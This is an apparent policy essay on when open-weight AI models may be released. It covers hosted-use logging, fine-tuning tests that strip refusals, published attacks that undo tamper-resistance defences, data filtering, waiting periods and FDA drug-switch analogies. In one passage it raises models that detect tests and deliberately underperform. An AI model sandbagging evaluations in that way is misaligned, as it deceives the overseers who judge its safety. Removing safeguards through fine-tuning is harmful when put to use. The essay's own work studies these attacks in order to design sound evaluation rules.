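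Independent auditors checking how staff handled flagged cases could read a sample of stored chats at the provider and report only their conclusions. But they cannot inspect chats that nobody stored, and they would need customers' permission to inspect logs that customers control. Users may also object to the auditors. Two OpenAI users filed a proposed class action against the company in September 2026, alleging that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of chats without consent (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

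The regulator could receive statistics instead of transcripts: confirmed cases for each harm, the detection rate from seeded tests, and the share of traffic that the provider logs in each channel. These statistics are much easier to share lawfully, but they depend on the provider's definitions, so an auditor should check how the provider counted. Testers must also plant cases in the unlogged channels. If they used only the logged ones, they would measure a 50% detection rate for Heron when the true rate might be 5%.

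### Whether to reward surveillance

Developers arguably deserve credit for closer monitoring. Otherwise, a developer could avoid finding misuse by selling zero data retention to every customer, then present the lack of recorded misuse as evidence that none occurred. Monitoring also protects people while the model is hosted, regardless of how much it informs the later decision about releasing the weights.

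More logging helps most with misuse that occurs a few times. Weak monitoring will probably catch a frequent fraud at least once, and a single attack may go undetected even with good monitoring. If Heron's developer logged everything, the chance of detecting each attempt would rise from 5% to 50%, and the chance of catching at least one of five independent attempts would rise from 23% to 97%.

Logging everything would reduce the privacy of everyone who uses the model, nearly all of them innocent, including many of the people whom publication is meant to help. The hospitals that want Heron's weights want them partly so that patients' details never leave the building. A rule that rewarded the developer for logging everything would press those hospitals to give up that privacy for a year to produce evidence that could not bring the estimated risk below 4.8%. A law should therefore not make permission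 to publish depend on how much a provider records about its customers.

Deleting logs for a good reason does not make a developer's remaining evidence any stronger. The people whom a published model might harm face the same risk whether its developer deleted the logs to protect patients or to avoid finding misuse. Developers will object that they should not suffer for keeping their promises. A provider that offers zero retention to a hospital has done nothing wrong, and the law should neither fine it nor presume that it is hiding something, but the provider still lacks the evidence those logs would have supplied.

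The fairest rule would treat unlogged traffic as unobserved. The developer would report how much of it there was, draw no conclusions from it, and fill the gap with tests that don't use customer data. A developer with strong privacy terms would then need better test results than one with detailed logs. But both would need the same tests for a danger like Heron's, which appears only after fine-tuning.

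## What evaluations can show about modified models

Hosted use cannot show what people could do with Heron after fine-tuning it, so someone has to fine-tune it and measure the result. Developers of open models have often reported an easier test, in which they send harmful requests to the released model and count the refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's study of its own open model, notes that Google and Meta estimated the possible harms of Gemma and Llama 3 this way.

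A model's refusal rate can be a poor measure of what it is able to do. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it to stop refusing and gave it further training in biology, the model scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%.

The refusal rate also depends on how people phrase their requests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests. But it refused none of the ten tasks that had it work step by step on turning software flaws into working attacks (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026).

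The useful measurement for open weights is how much harmful ability skilled people can bring out of the model, a process researchers call elicitation. In the first stage, testers remove the model's refusals to see which harmful abilities it already has. They then train it on specialised material to see what an attacker could add. Meta's July test of a "helpful-only" Muse Spark covered only the first stage. Testers should be as capable as the best-equipped people likely to modify the model.

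### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained the model to be harmful in biology and hacking. It assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget of at least $1 million. This attacker could do substantial extra training but not build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI left out self-improvement, the third danger it tracks, because it judged the model far from a dangerous level of that ability.

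Some further training was enough to make the model refuse almost no unsafe prompts while keeping its general abilities. For biology, OpenAI also trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist data. The model got extra practice in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the task where it was furthest behind human experts. OpenAI then compared the resulting model with its closed model o3 and three open models.

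| Biology test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long-form questions on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better |

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with o3 because it had already rated o3 below its "high" threshold, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If o3 is below the threshold and gpt-oss is mostly weaker than o3, gpt-oss should be below it too. This reasoning is sound only if OpenAI rated o3 correctly. o3 was probably not far below the threshold, since OpenAI had begun to treat ChatGPT Agent as "high" in biology a few weeks before releasing gpt-oss.

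The hacking results were less worrying. OpenAI trained the model on 264 exercises from hacking competitions and tested it on harder ones. Its score rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, no model succeeded without hints. The model had never refused the hacking tests, so removing refusals could not help. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve 75% of them. An attacker privately searching open-source code for flaws might manage that many attempts, but an attacker trying them on a live system would probably attract attention.

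SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, took part in four further biology tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. The tests left out Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, which came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis. The results were a useful check on OpenAI's choice of tests but a weaker check on the training, because OpenAI had modified the model itself, and training it badly would have produced a reassuringly low score.

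OpenAI acknowledged that it might have missed some of what gpt-oss could do. Its training sets were small, with no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws, and its tools were simple. It did not try restoring the biology documents it had filtered out of the original training data. It also tested a near-final version of the model rather than the published one, and it did not fine-tune the competing models. Even so, the study is much better evidence for a decision about open weights than any refusal rate. It supports the limited claim that a well-funded team using OpenAI's methods in 2025 could not make gpt-oss much more dangerous in biology or hacking than the models people already had.

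### Tests of newer open models

A month before OpenAI's study, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no evidence in public disclosures that leading developers of open models rigorously tested them for dangers with the safeguards removed. Government institutes have since tested much more capable open models, but in the tests they have published, they put little effort into modifying the models.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 in the weeks after its release in June 2026. It ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, so it could have modified them, but it did not test a version with the trained-in refusals removed. It described its results on safeguards as a lower bound because they covered only misuse by prompting. Its biology test recorded whether the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so the result is weak evidence of the model's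 ability in biology. Z.ai had reported no results on hacking or safeguards. UK AISI, which tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on hacking, also made no special effort to bring out their abilities and said it had probably underestimated them slightly.

UK AISI and CAISI tested another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, before its weights came out. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The institutes published their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. In 41 tasks based on flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, while the strongest models did so in 20 tasks on average. But in one of ten attempts, it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

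This is roughly the timing that a release law would require, with an outside test after the hosted launch and before the weights are published. But the report came only four days before the planned release. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes could run only a selection of hacking tests, and they reported no fine-tuning.

How much the missing fine-tuning matters depends on the danger. With gpt-oss, fine-tuning made a large difference in biology and almost none in hacking. Kimi K3's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting attacks, so the institutes' hacking scores may be close to what the weights allow without further training. But this is a guess based on a single model in 2025. Models are now much better at long tasks, and specialised training might add more once general weaknesses no longer cause a model to fail.

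Opinion among developers may be shifting. Tse and colleagues, in a framework co-written with Z.ai, now call worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning necessary before an open release. They report that Z.ai completed its safety evaluations of GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights, but they don't say whether those evaluations included fine-tuning the model.

### Whether safeguards survive modification

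A developer's claim that its safeguards resist tampering may not justify skipping such a test, because outsiders who have checked claims like this have usually found them too optimistic. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open models in nine ways, trying 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. Five of the models were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened against tampering. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge, because a model that complies but has lost its abilities is of little use to a criminal.

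None of the 21 models resisted every attack. Under its worst attack, each scored above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines willingness to answer harmful questions with how specific and convincing the answers are. Most of these models were small, with up to 8 billion parameters, and many probably contained little dangerous knowledge. The result is strong evidence that refusals do not last when a model is altered, but it does not show how much harm the altered models could do.

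Some defences had seemed stronger than they were, partly because researchers tested their own work too gently. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-examined two of them. The developers of one, TAR, had tried to make a model forget knowledge related to biological weapons and reported that the defence withstood up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues repeated three of the developers' own attacks five times each, changing only the random order of the training data. Before the attacks, the defended model scored about 25% on a multiple-choice test, the same as guessing. In the most successful run of each attack, its score rose above 60%, close to that of the original model without the defence.

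Random variation matters because the attacker can keep trying. If an attack works 30% of the time, a researcher who runs it once will probably conclude that the defence holds. An attacker who runs it five times has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

Qi and colleagues also found that some of the apparent forgetting came from how the testers asked the questions. When they put the questions in the model's normal chat format, an earlier version of TAR scored above 45%. A later version fixed this, but it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense, and it scored about 5% on a test of school mathematics, compared with 74% for the undefended model. A model can thus score low on a test of dangerous knowledge because the defence has damaged it generally. A developer that relies on such a defence should have to show that the model is still good enough to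 bring the claimed benefits.

None of this rules out a durable safeguard, but the developer should state what it withstands. Qi and colleagues compare this to how safes are rated. A safe with the American TL-15 rating must withstand an expert using a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A buyer can use that information, whereas a claim that the safe is "burglar-proof" would be false. Similarly, a developer could claim that its safeguard resists a particular amount of training on particular kinds of data by a team with a particular budget.

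### Filtering the training data

Filtering dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data has worked better than trying to suppress it after the model has learned it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, one on ordinary data and others on data from which they had removed documents about potentially dangerous biology. One version of the filter searched for suspicious keywords and passed the matches to a small classifier, which used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every match, about 8% of all documents in the main training stage. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

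The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing material. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant scientific text, far more than models with defences added after training. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not give them the knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of the other defences.

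These are the best published results for any safeguard in open weights, but each attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, or about $100 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. That is around a ten-thousandth of the smallest budget that fits OpenAI's attacker. The two figures are not directly comparable, because fine-tuning a larger model would cost more. Still, the experiment does not show what a well-funded team could do.

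A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous text in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues prevented this by adding a second defence that disrupts the model's processing of dangerous topics. But no combination of defences they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. They point out that someone who can already find such text may gain little from the model, which would limit the damage from this weakness.

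Other attempts at filtering have been less effective. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data for hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half. It then compared the model with o4-mini, which was trained without that cut, and found no visible difference in biology after removing o4-mini's refusals. This does not contradict O'Brien and colleagues' result, because halving a dataset is much milder than removing it. But it shows that "we filtered the training data" can describe measures with very different effects. Casper and colleagues complain that developers often don't report how much data they removed, which makes their results hard to compare.

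How well filtering works also depends on the subject. Casper and colleagues conclude that it works for whole fields of science but not for narrow topics or simple tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. It is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. It has also done poorly in models trained on biological sequences instead of ordinary text. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning quickly restored the excluded knowledge in some cases, and that traces of dangerous information may remain in the model even without fine-tuning. A developer that has filtered its data should therefore still have to run the fine-tuning test, though it has a better chance of passing.

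### Why a passed test may be wrong

Suppose testers spend $1 million training Heron to help with harmful tasks, and it scores 46% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting where experts score 54%. The developer concludes that Heron lacks expert ability, but a later user with more money or skill might train it to score higher.

Testers can best protect against this by stating their budget and reporting results at several levels of spending. If Heron scored 30% after $10,000 of training, 38% after $100,000 and 46% after $1 million, each tenfold increase added eight points, and $10 million might bring it to the experts' level. If it instead scored 44%, 46% and 46%, more money had apparently stopped helping. The final score is the same in both cases, but the first needs a much larger safety margin. OpenAI similarly checked whether more computing power at the time of use would raise gpt-oss's biology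 scores, and found that it did not.

Tools also improve after release. 10a Labs found that by late 2025, removing a model's refusals took a single command. A forum post, *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, argues that attackers can now have an AI model help with the engineering, in which case a safeguard mostly just adds to the resources they need. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting whenever the training data, training methods, tools or form of release change materially, which would catch methods that appeared during the hosted stage. A test after the weights are published can only warn defenders and inform decisions about the next model, so the safety margin must cover the whole period in which the weights will be useful. The margin can be smaller if the model passed because it lacks knowledge, since a new tool may remove refusals at once but an attacker still needs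 data to teach the model something new.

A model may also detect that it is being tested and deliberately underperform, which would make it look less capable than it is. Tse and colleagues warn that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Testers can partly address this with fine-tuning, by rewarding the model for correct answers until its score reflects its ability. If Heron's score jumped from 20% to 50% after a few minutes of training, the most likely explanation would be that it already had the capability. Testers who hold the weights can also look inside the model for signs that it detects tests. Neither method is certain to catch a model that consistently underperforms, which is another reason for a safety margin.

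Even an accurate score may not predict real harm well. On the biology test that O'Brien and colleagues started from, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They removed items that other models could answer without seeing the question, and also had their models judge each answer separately. The simulated company network that Kimi K3 attacked in a hacking test had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The UK and US institutes therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them.

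OpenAI's biology tests mostly measured harmless stand-ins for the steps in an attack. A regulator can learn more from low scores on such tests than from high ones. If an attack takes five skills and Heron lacks one of them, Heron cannot carry a novice through it, but a high score on one skill does not show that Heron has the other four. Low scores are less reassuring about experts, who may already have the skill that Heron lacks. A developer can make the tests more informative by testing each difficult step in more than one way and using unpublished questions. For one of its tests, OpenAI had scientists with doctorates write up laboratory procedures that they had used and that were not available online, then gave the questions to 12 experts for comparison.

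The last problem is that the tester may want a particular result. For gpt-oss, OpenAI chose the training methods, most of the tests and the models for comparison, and then decided whether to publish. A tester can get a low score for dangerous ability without falsifying anything, just by training the model badly. Defence research has a similar problem. Hossain and colleagues note that researchers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers have found that the best resist only several hundred.

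Outside teams are the obvious remedy if they receive the weights and have enough time, but they can have their own interests. A testing company that developers pay wants to be hired again, and CAISI is an American agency that compares Chinese models with American ones. A law could reduce the effect of these interests by counting the highest credible score, whoever obtained it. A developer would then gain nothing from half-hearted training if an outside team was likely to do better.

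Regulators can also measure how good the testers are by having another team hide a known dangerous ability in some models, mix these with harmless ones and see which ones the testers catch. Suppose the testers catch 16 of the 20 dangerous models. Their estimated detection rate is 80%, but with so few models the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. For a pass to justify publishing Heron, the test has to catch more than 55% of dangerous models, or about 60% if it wrongly fails a tenth of safe ones. These testers are probably good enough, but the regulator would want a larger trial before relying on them. Abilities hidden on purpose may also be easier or harder to find than those a model picks up in ordinary training.

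### What a statute could specify

If a law requires only that a developer "evaluate" a model before publishing its weights, the developer might comply by measuring the model's refusal rate. The law, or a regulator acting under it, should settle seven points.

| Point | A possible rule |
|---|---|
| Tested version | The exact weights the developer will publish, a copy without refusals, and a copy trained toward each listed harm |
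| Attacker's budget | A stated amount of money, time, data and expertise, with results at several levels of spending |
| Domains | A separate result for each listed harm to which the model could contribute |
| Comparison model | The most capable open model for that harm, modified with the same effort |
| Pass mark | A score that the regulator sets before testing, with a safety margin |
| Independence | An outside team that holds the weights before release, with the highest credible score counting |
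| Publication | Results, budgets and limitations in public, and dangerous details to the regulator only |

The first rule would have required OpenAI to repeat at least its most important tests on the final version of gpt-oss. It would also prevent a developer from testing one model and then publishing a further-trained version, even if the extra training was meant to improve safety. The regulator could record a digital fingerprint of the tested file, so anyone who downloaded the weights could check that they matched.

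The budget a test should assume for an attacker depends on the harm. For an epidemic, the test should simulate a well-funded team, because one success could be enough. For fraud, a test of cheap modifications may show more than a test that costs $1 million, since most of the damage would come from large numbers of people with little money or skill. Matching the budget to the harm would also spare small developers the most expensive tests unless their models raised the most serious concerns.

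A pass mark must allow for chance as well as stronger attackers. OpenAI's test with unpublished procedures compared models and experts on 52 questions. If we treat those questions as a random sample of the problems an attacker might face, a score of 40% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. A regulator that set the pass mark at 45% could not be confident that a model scoring 40% was below it. The pass mark should therefore apply to the upper end of the range, which gives developers a reason to use longer tests.

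Heron would fail in biology under any sensible threshold, so its developer would have to rely on the comparison with the other open model. OpenAI said it lacked the capacity to fine-tune every competing model in the same way as its own. A regulator could keep modified copies of the leading open models under tight security and give approved testers access, so that each new applicant would not have to repeat the fine-tuning.

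Publishing the results lets other researchers find mistakes, as Qi and colleagues did with the two defences. Developers can do this without giving attackers instructions. OpenAI, for example, described its training only in general terms and did not release the modified weights. A law could require developers to give the regulator the withheld details and weights in confidence. The developer should also have to register each test before it starts and report the result even if the model fails. Otherwise it could commission five tests and submit only the one with the lowest score for dangerous ability.

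## What elapsed time shows

A waiting period is the easiest requirement for a regulator to check, because it only involves counting the days between a model's hosted launch and the publication of its weights. But Heron's weights are the same on its 300th day of hosting as on its first, so waiting makes publication safer only if people learn something about Heron or the world around it changes in that time.

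Four such changes are plausible, and each would leave a different record.

| What may happen during the wait | Record that would show it |
|---|---|
| The provider observes more use | New accounts, the share of traffic logged and the detection rate |
| Testers bring out more of the model's ability | Repeated scores from the same weights, with the methods and spending behind each |
| Defenders prepare | Flaws fixed, updates installed, new checks in operation |
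| Comparable open models appear | Tests of the model alongside one that people can already download |

A law that only set a number of days would not guarantee any of these, and the time a model spends in the voluntary US federal review does not guarantee them either.

### How much a longer record adds

If Heron gains new accounts at a steady rate and nobody misuses it, doubling the length of the hosted stage halves the upper limit on the rate of misuse. With perfect detection and 100,000 new accounts a year, the 3/n rule gives a limit of 3 misusing accounts per 100,000 after one year, 1.5 after two and 0.75 after four. A second year with the same 100,000 customers would add less evidence than a year with new ones, because people who used the model honestly for one year will probably continue to do so.

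The estimated risk of publication also falls slowly. Suppose hosted use could reveal every danger behind the 10% starting estimate, and each year of hosting has an independent 20% chance of exposing Heron if it is dangerous. If hosting reveals no danger, the estimated risk falls to 8.2% after one year, 6.6% after two, 5.4% after three and 4.4% after four. Heron would need four clean years to get below the 4.8% at which publication becomes worthwhile, and by then few people would want it. If the danger appears only after fine-tuning, the estimated risk is still 10% after four years.

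### Testers may find more danger

More time can also weaken the case for publication, because testers learn which tools and budgets suit a model as they work with it. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a study by Lyptus Research that measured models' hacking ability by how long the tasks they completed would take a person. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex managed tasks of about 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million, so testers who stopped at the smaller budget would have badly underestimated it.

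Further training can have a similar effect. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said that the model used the same base as GLM-5.2, released in June, and that every gain came from later training. Most attackers could not match Z.ai's training, but the example shows how much ability a developer can add to an unchanged base model within months.

A regulator should therefore look at how a model's score changes from month to month, as well as with spending. If the score is still rising, another month of testing would be worth the delay. If nobody tests Heron after the first month, its score stays the same however long it is hosted, and the regulator learns nothing about its ability from the extra months.

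### Whether defenders use the time

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the gap between the most advanced models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", during which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Toner argues that the gap cannot last because, although the best model keeps getting more expensive to build, the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, includes a 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer chips match the frontier within a year. A government that tried to keep a dangerous ability from spreading forever would need increasingly intrusive controls.

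She suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying open release a little and by testing models early enough to see an ability coming. Neither step helps unless somebody acts on the warning. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already urged governments to work on reducing the harm from a given ability once it has spread.

Computer security has a similar delay. Researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker privately and publish the details later. Google's Project Zero, for example, has long given makers 90 days to fix a flaw, plus another 30 for users to install the fix. The deadline gives the maker time to act and stops it from delaying forever. A waiting period for weights differs because the maker of a flawed program knows exactly what to fix, whereas a published model lets many people look for flaws that nobody has listed yet.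 Defenders can use the wait well only if they have access to the model, or to one at least as good, and look for those flaws first.

Mozilla had early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months. A skilled team with one of the best models can evidently fix many security bugs in a month.

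However, a fix protects people only after they install it, and it can show attackers where the flaw was. Firefox's code is public, so a fix may be visible before the update reaches users. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (2026), Ament, Edelman and colleagues used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could build eight working attacks from 18 Firefox patches, and eight more from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. A regulator assessing whether defenders have used the time should therefore ask how many users have installed the updates, as well as how many flaws the software makers have fixed.

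Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and 143 days later Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which was somewhat worse at hacking. In between, according to *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) called on organisations to prepare. Whether the preparation was enough is disputed. About a month after GLM-5.3's release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert saw little public evidence of new harm and concluded that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had become public in April. A surge of critical flaws followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He took reports of overstretched security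 staff as a sign that the system was working.

The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release are weak evidence for Lambert's claim about April. By late August, defenders had had more than four months to fix flaws, many of them with the help of closed models. If little happened, it may be because they had used that time. The rise in reported flaws in October is just as hard to interpret, because defenders also find and report flaws.

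### Why biology needs longer

Biological defences take longer to put in place than software fixes, which a company can send to millions of machines overnight. Those on Toner's list include vaccines that work against many viruses, stockpiles of protective equipment, better outbreak monitoring, and screening of customers who order DNA. Screening and stockpiles might take a year or two. A new kind of vaccine could take much longer, and the research may fail.

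Defences are slower in biology, but that does not make the buffer longer. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on both biological and hacking tasks. If a vaccine programme needs five years, a three-month wait covers 5% of that time. The same wait could be enough to fix most of the serious flaws a model finds in a web browser.

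Software defences aren't always faster to put in place than biological ones. Hospitals and power companies run old systems that they can't easily update, and Toner warns that it may be extremely difficult to change how operators of critical infrastructure handle security. DNA suppliers, however, could start screening orders fairly soon. A developer that relies on a delay to give defences time should therefore name the defence it expects, say who will build it and report whether it is working. A few months of API access does not justify releasing the weights if the defence is a vaccine that does not exist yet.

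### How far open models trail closed ones

While a model is available only through an API, other developers may release open-weight models that can do the same things, which would lower the added risk of releasing the first model's weights. Two recent estimates suggest how soon this might happen.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a general index of ability to find when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

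*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) is the other estimate, made for Epoch AI in October using an index of cybersecurity tests. GLM-5.3 was the best open model, scoring 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, place that score between those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They caution that some models' scores come from only a few tests.

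These estimates do not conflict, because they cover different abilities, models and dates. Epoch AI's figure for general ability is also lower than its figure for hacking. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average lag of four months since January.

Both headline figures also include time that had passed since the open model came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the other 29 days passed afterwards. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for seven weeks when Lee and Barry made their comparison, so its lag at release was closer to five months. This fits UK AISI's tests, which compared release dates and found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed closed models in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

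The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can prepare a model for tests they have seen. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the true lag longer.

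A regulator can use these figures for planning. If a closed model gains a dangerous hacking ability today, defenders should expect an open model to match it in roughly half a year, and perhaps sooner. But an average lag doesn't show that waiting has lowered Heron's added risk. To show that, Heron's developer has to name an existing open model and test it alongside Heron for the same harm.

In the 98 days between Meta's API launch of Muse Spark 1.1 and its release of Muse Spark Open, Moonshot published Kimi K3 and Z.ai published GLM-5.3. Lambert ranks both above Meta's open model in general performance, so waiting gave Meta a better argument that its weights would add little to what was already available. But Meta had rated version 1.1 "high risk" in biology without safeguards, and a general ranking does not show whether Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 could give an attacker the same help in biology.

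### If every developer waits for another

Suppose two companies each host a model with a dangerous ability that no open model has, and the law lets either publish its weights only once a comparable open model exists. Neither can go first, so the added risk of publishing stays the same while they wait. If a third company outside the law's reach publishes such a model, the other two can follow the next day, although nobody has judged the ability safe to release.

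In that case, waiting has only let someone else make the decision. The ability is no safer, and society bears the risk anyway. Under a cumulative cap on risk, the regulator would at least notice.

The circularity also affects the lag figures, which come from a period when developers were mostly free to publish when they liked. If every major government allowed developers to publish only after a rival had, the lag would grow, and a developer told to expect a comparable open model in three months might still be waiting after a year.

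### Kimi K3's eleven days

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own apps and API on 16 July 2026 (17 July in China) and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) explained that the company was working with open-source maintainers and the firms that would host the model to settle technical details and ensure a reliable rollout. Moonshot therefore set the release date before outsiders had tested the model.

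Moonshot had only eleven days to observe use. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that the company stopped taking new subscriptions after three days because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Even with steady use, perfect monitoring and no recorded misuse, eleven days would have supported an upper limit on the rate of misuse about 33 times as high as a full year would.

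In a joint test, UK AISI and CAISI found Kimi K3 better at hacking than GLM-5.2, the strongest open model at the time. Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of building attacks from known flaws, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. On the simulated company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. So no open model had matched Kimi K3 at hacking by the time the results came out. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 a month after Kimi K3's weights were released.

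The 11 days between Kimi K3's hosted release and the release of its weights mattered less to defenders than the months before them. By Raschka's measure, a publicly available closed model had matched K3's general ability 95 days before the weights came out, so Moonshot's decision to host the model first accounted for only the last 11 of those days. The government test appeared four days before the weights did, which left very little time for a hospital or a power company to change anything.

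The hosting companies seem to have used the time best. Moonshot published the weights late on 27 July. 李 (2026), in *Kimi K3全栈开源，创下平台成立以来最快发布增长纪录*, reports that Huawei, Alibaba Cloud, Nebius, Baseten and Fireworks had systems ready for the model on the first day, and that nearly 3,700 developers were waiting to download it half an hour before it went up. Time to prepare is a benefit of a hosted stage, but the companies' readiness is not evidence that the model is safe.

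GLM-5.3's hosted stage also lasted about two weeks, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai used it for safety evaluation with vetted security partners. Those partners could at least look for flaws before the public had the model, although two weeks is much shorter than the 90 days Project Zero gives a company to fix a single flaw.

UK AISI planned to run the same set of hacking tests on Kimi K3 as on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, but only after the weights were public.

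## Combining the evidence and testing between the two stages

A hosted record, a fine-tuning test and a waiting period each leave part of Heron's risk unexamined, so a regulator has to combine them and find a way to examine what they all miss. Regulators of medicines and of genetically modified organisms face a similar problem when they decide whether people can use a supervised product without supervision.

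### Selling a prescription drug over the counter

While a drug needs a prescription, doctors decide who takes it and watch for problems. An American company that wants to sell it over the counter must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The law firm Hogan Lovells explains that the FDA must approve the switch if public health does not require a prescription and the drug is safe and effective for people who treat themselves by following the label.

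Prescription data help to show that a drug works and what side effects it has. They say little about what people will do without a doctor, so the FDA also looks at three kinds of consumer study:

- label comprehension: whether people understand the label
- self-selection: whether they judge correctly if the drug is right for them
- actual use: whether buyers take it properly on their own

In July 2023, the FDA approved over-the-counter sale of the contraceptive pill Opill. It had first approved the pill's active ingredient for prescription use in 1973. Karen Murry, a deputy director at the agency, explained the decision in a *Decisional Memorandum* (2023). More than 90% of participants in the comprehension study understood that they had to take a tablet at the same time every day. Because the pill's hormone might worsen some cancers, the company also tested 206 people with current or past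 breast cancer, and 95% of them correctly decided not to use the pill.

In the actual-use study, about 30% of participants reported taking more tablets than they had received. Nobody found out why, though Murry suspected a confusing electronic diary or payments that encouraged over-reporting. The FDA still approved the switch. The pill had few serious risks, and the study suggested about 4.4 pregnancies per 100 users a year, compared with 14 to 28 for condoms and spermicides.

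Merck was less successful with lovastatin, a cholesterol drug sold as Mevacor. FDA advisers considered over-the-counter sale for the third time in December 2007, after Merck had tested more than 1,400 people in a simulated shop. According to MDedge's *FDA Panel Rejects OTC Switch for Lovastatin*, only about 72% judged correctly whether the drug suited them. In one group of 662, 439 people rightly rejected it, 34 rightly chose it and 189 were wrong. The advisers generally agreed that the drug was safe and effective, but voted 10–2 against the switch. The FDA then refused the switch and, Merck said, asked for a revised label and more data.

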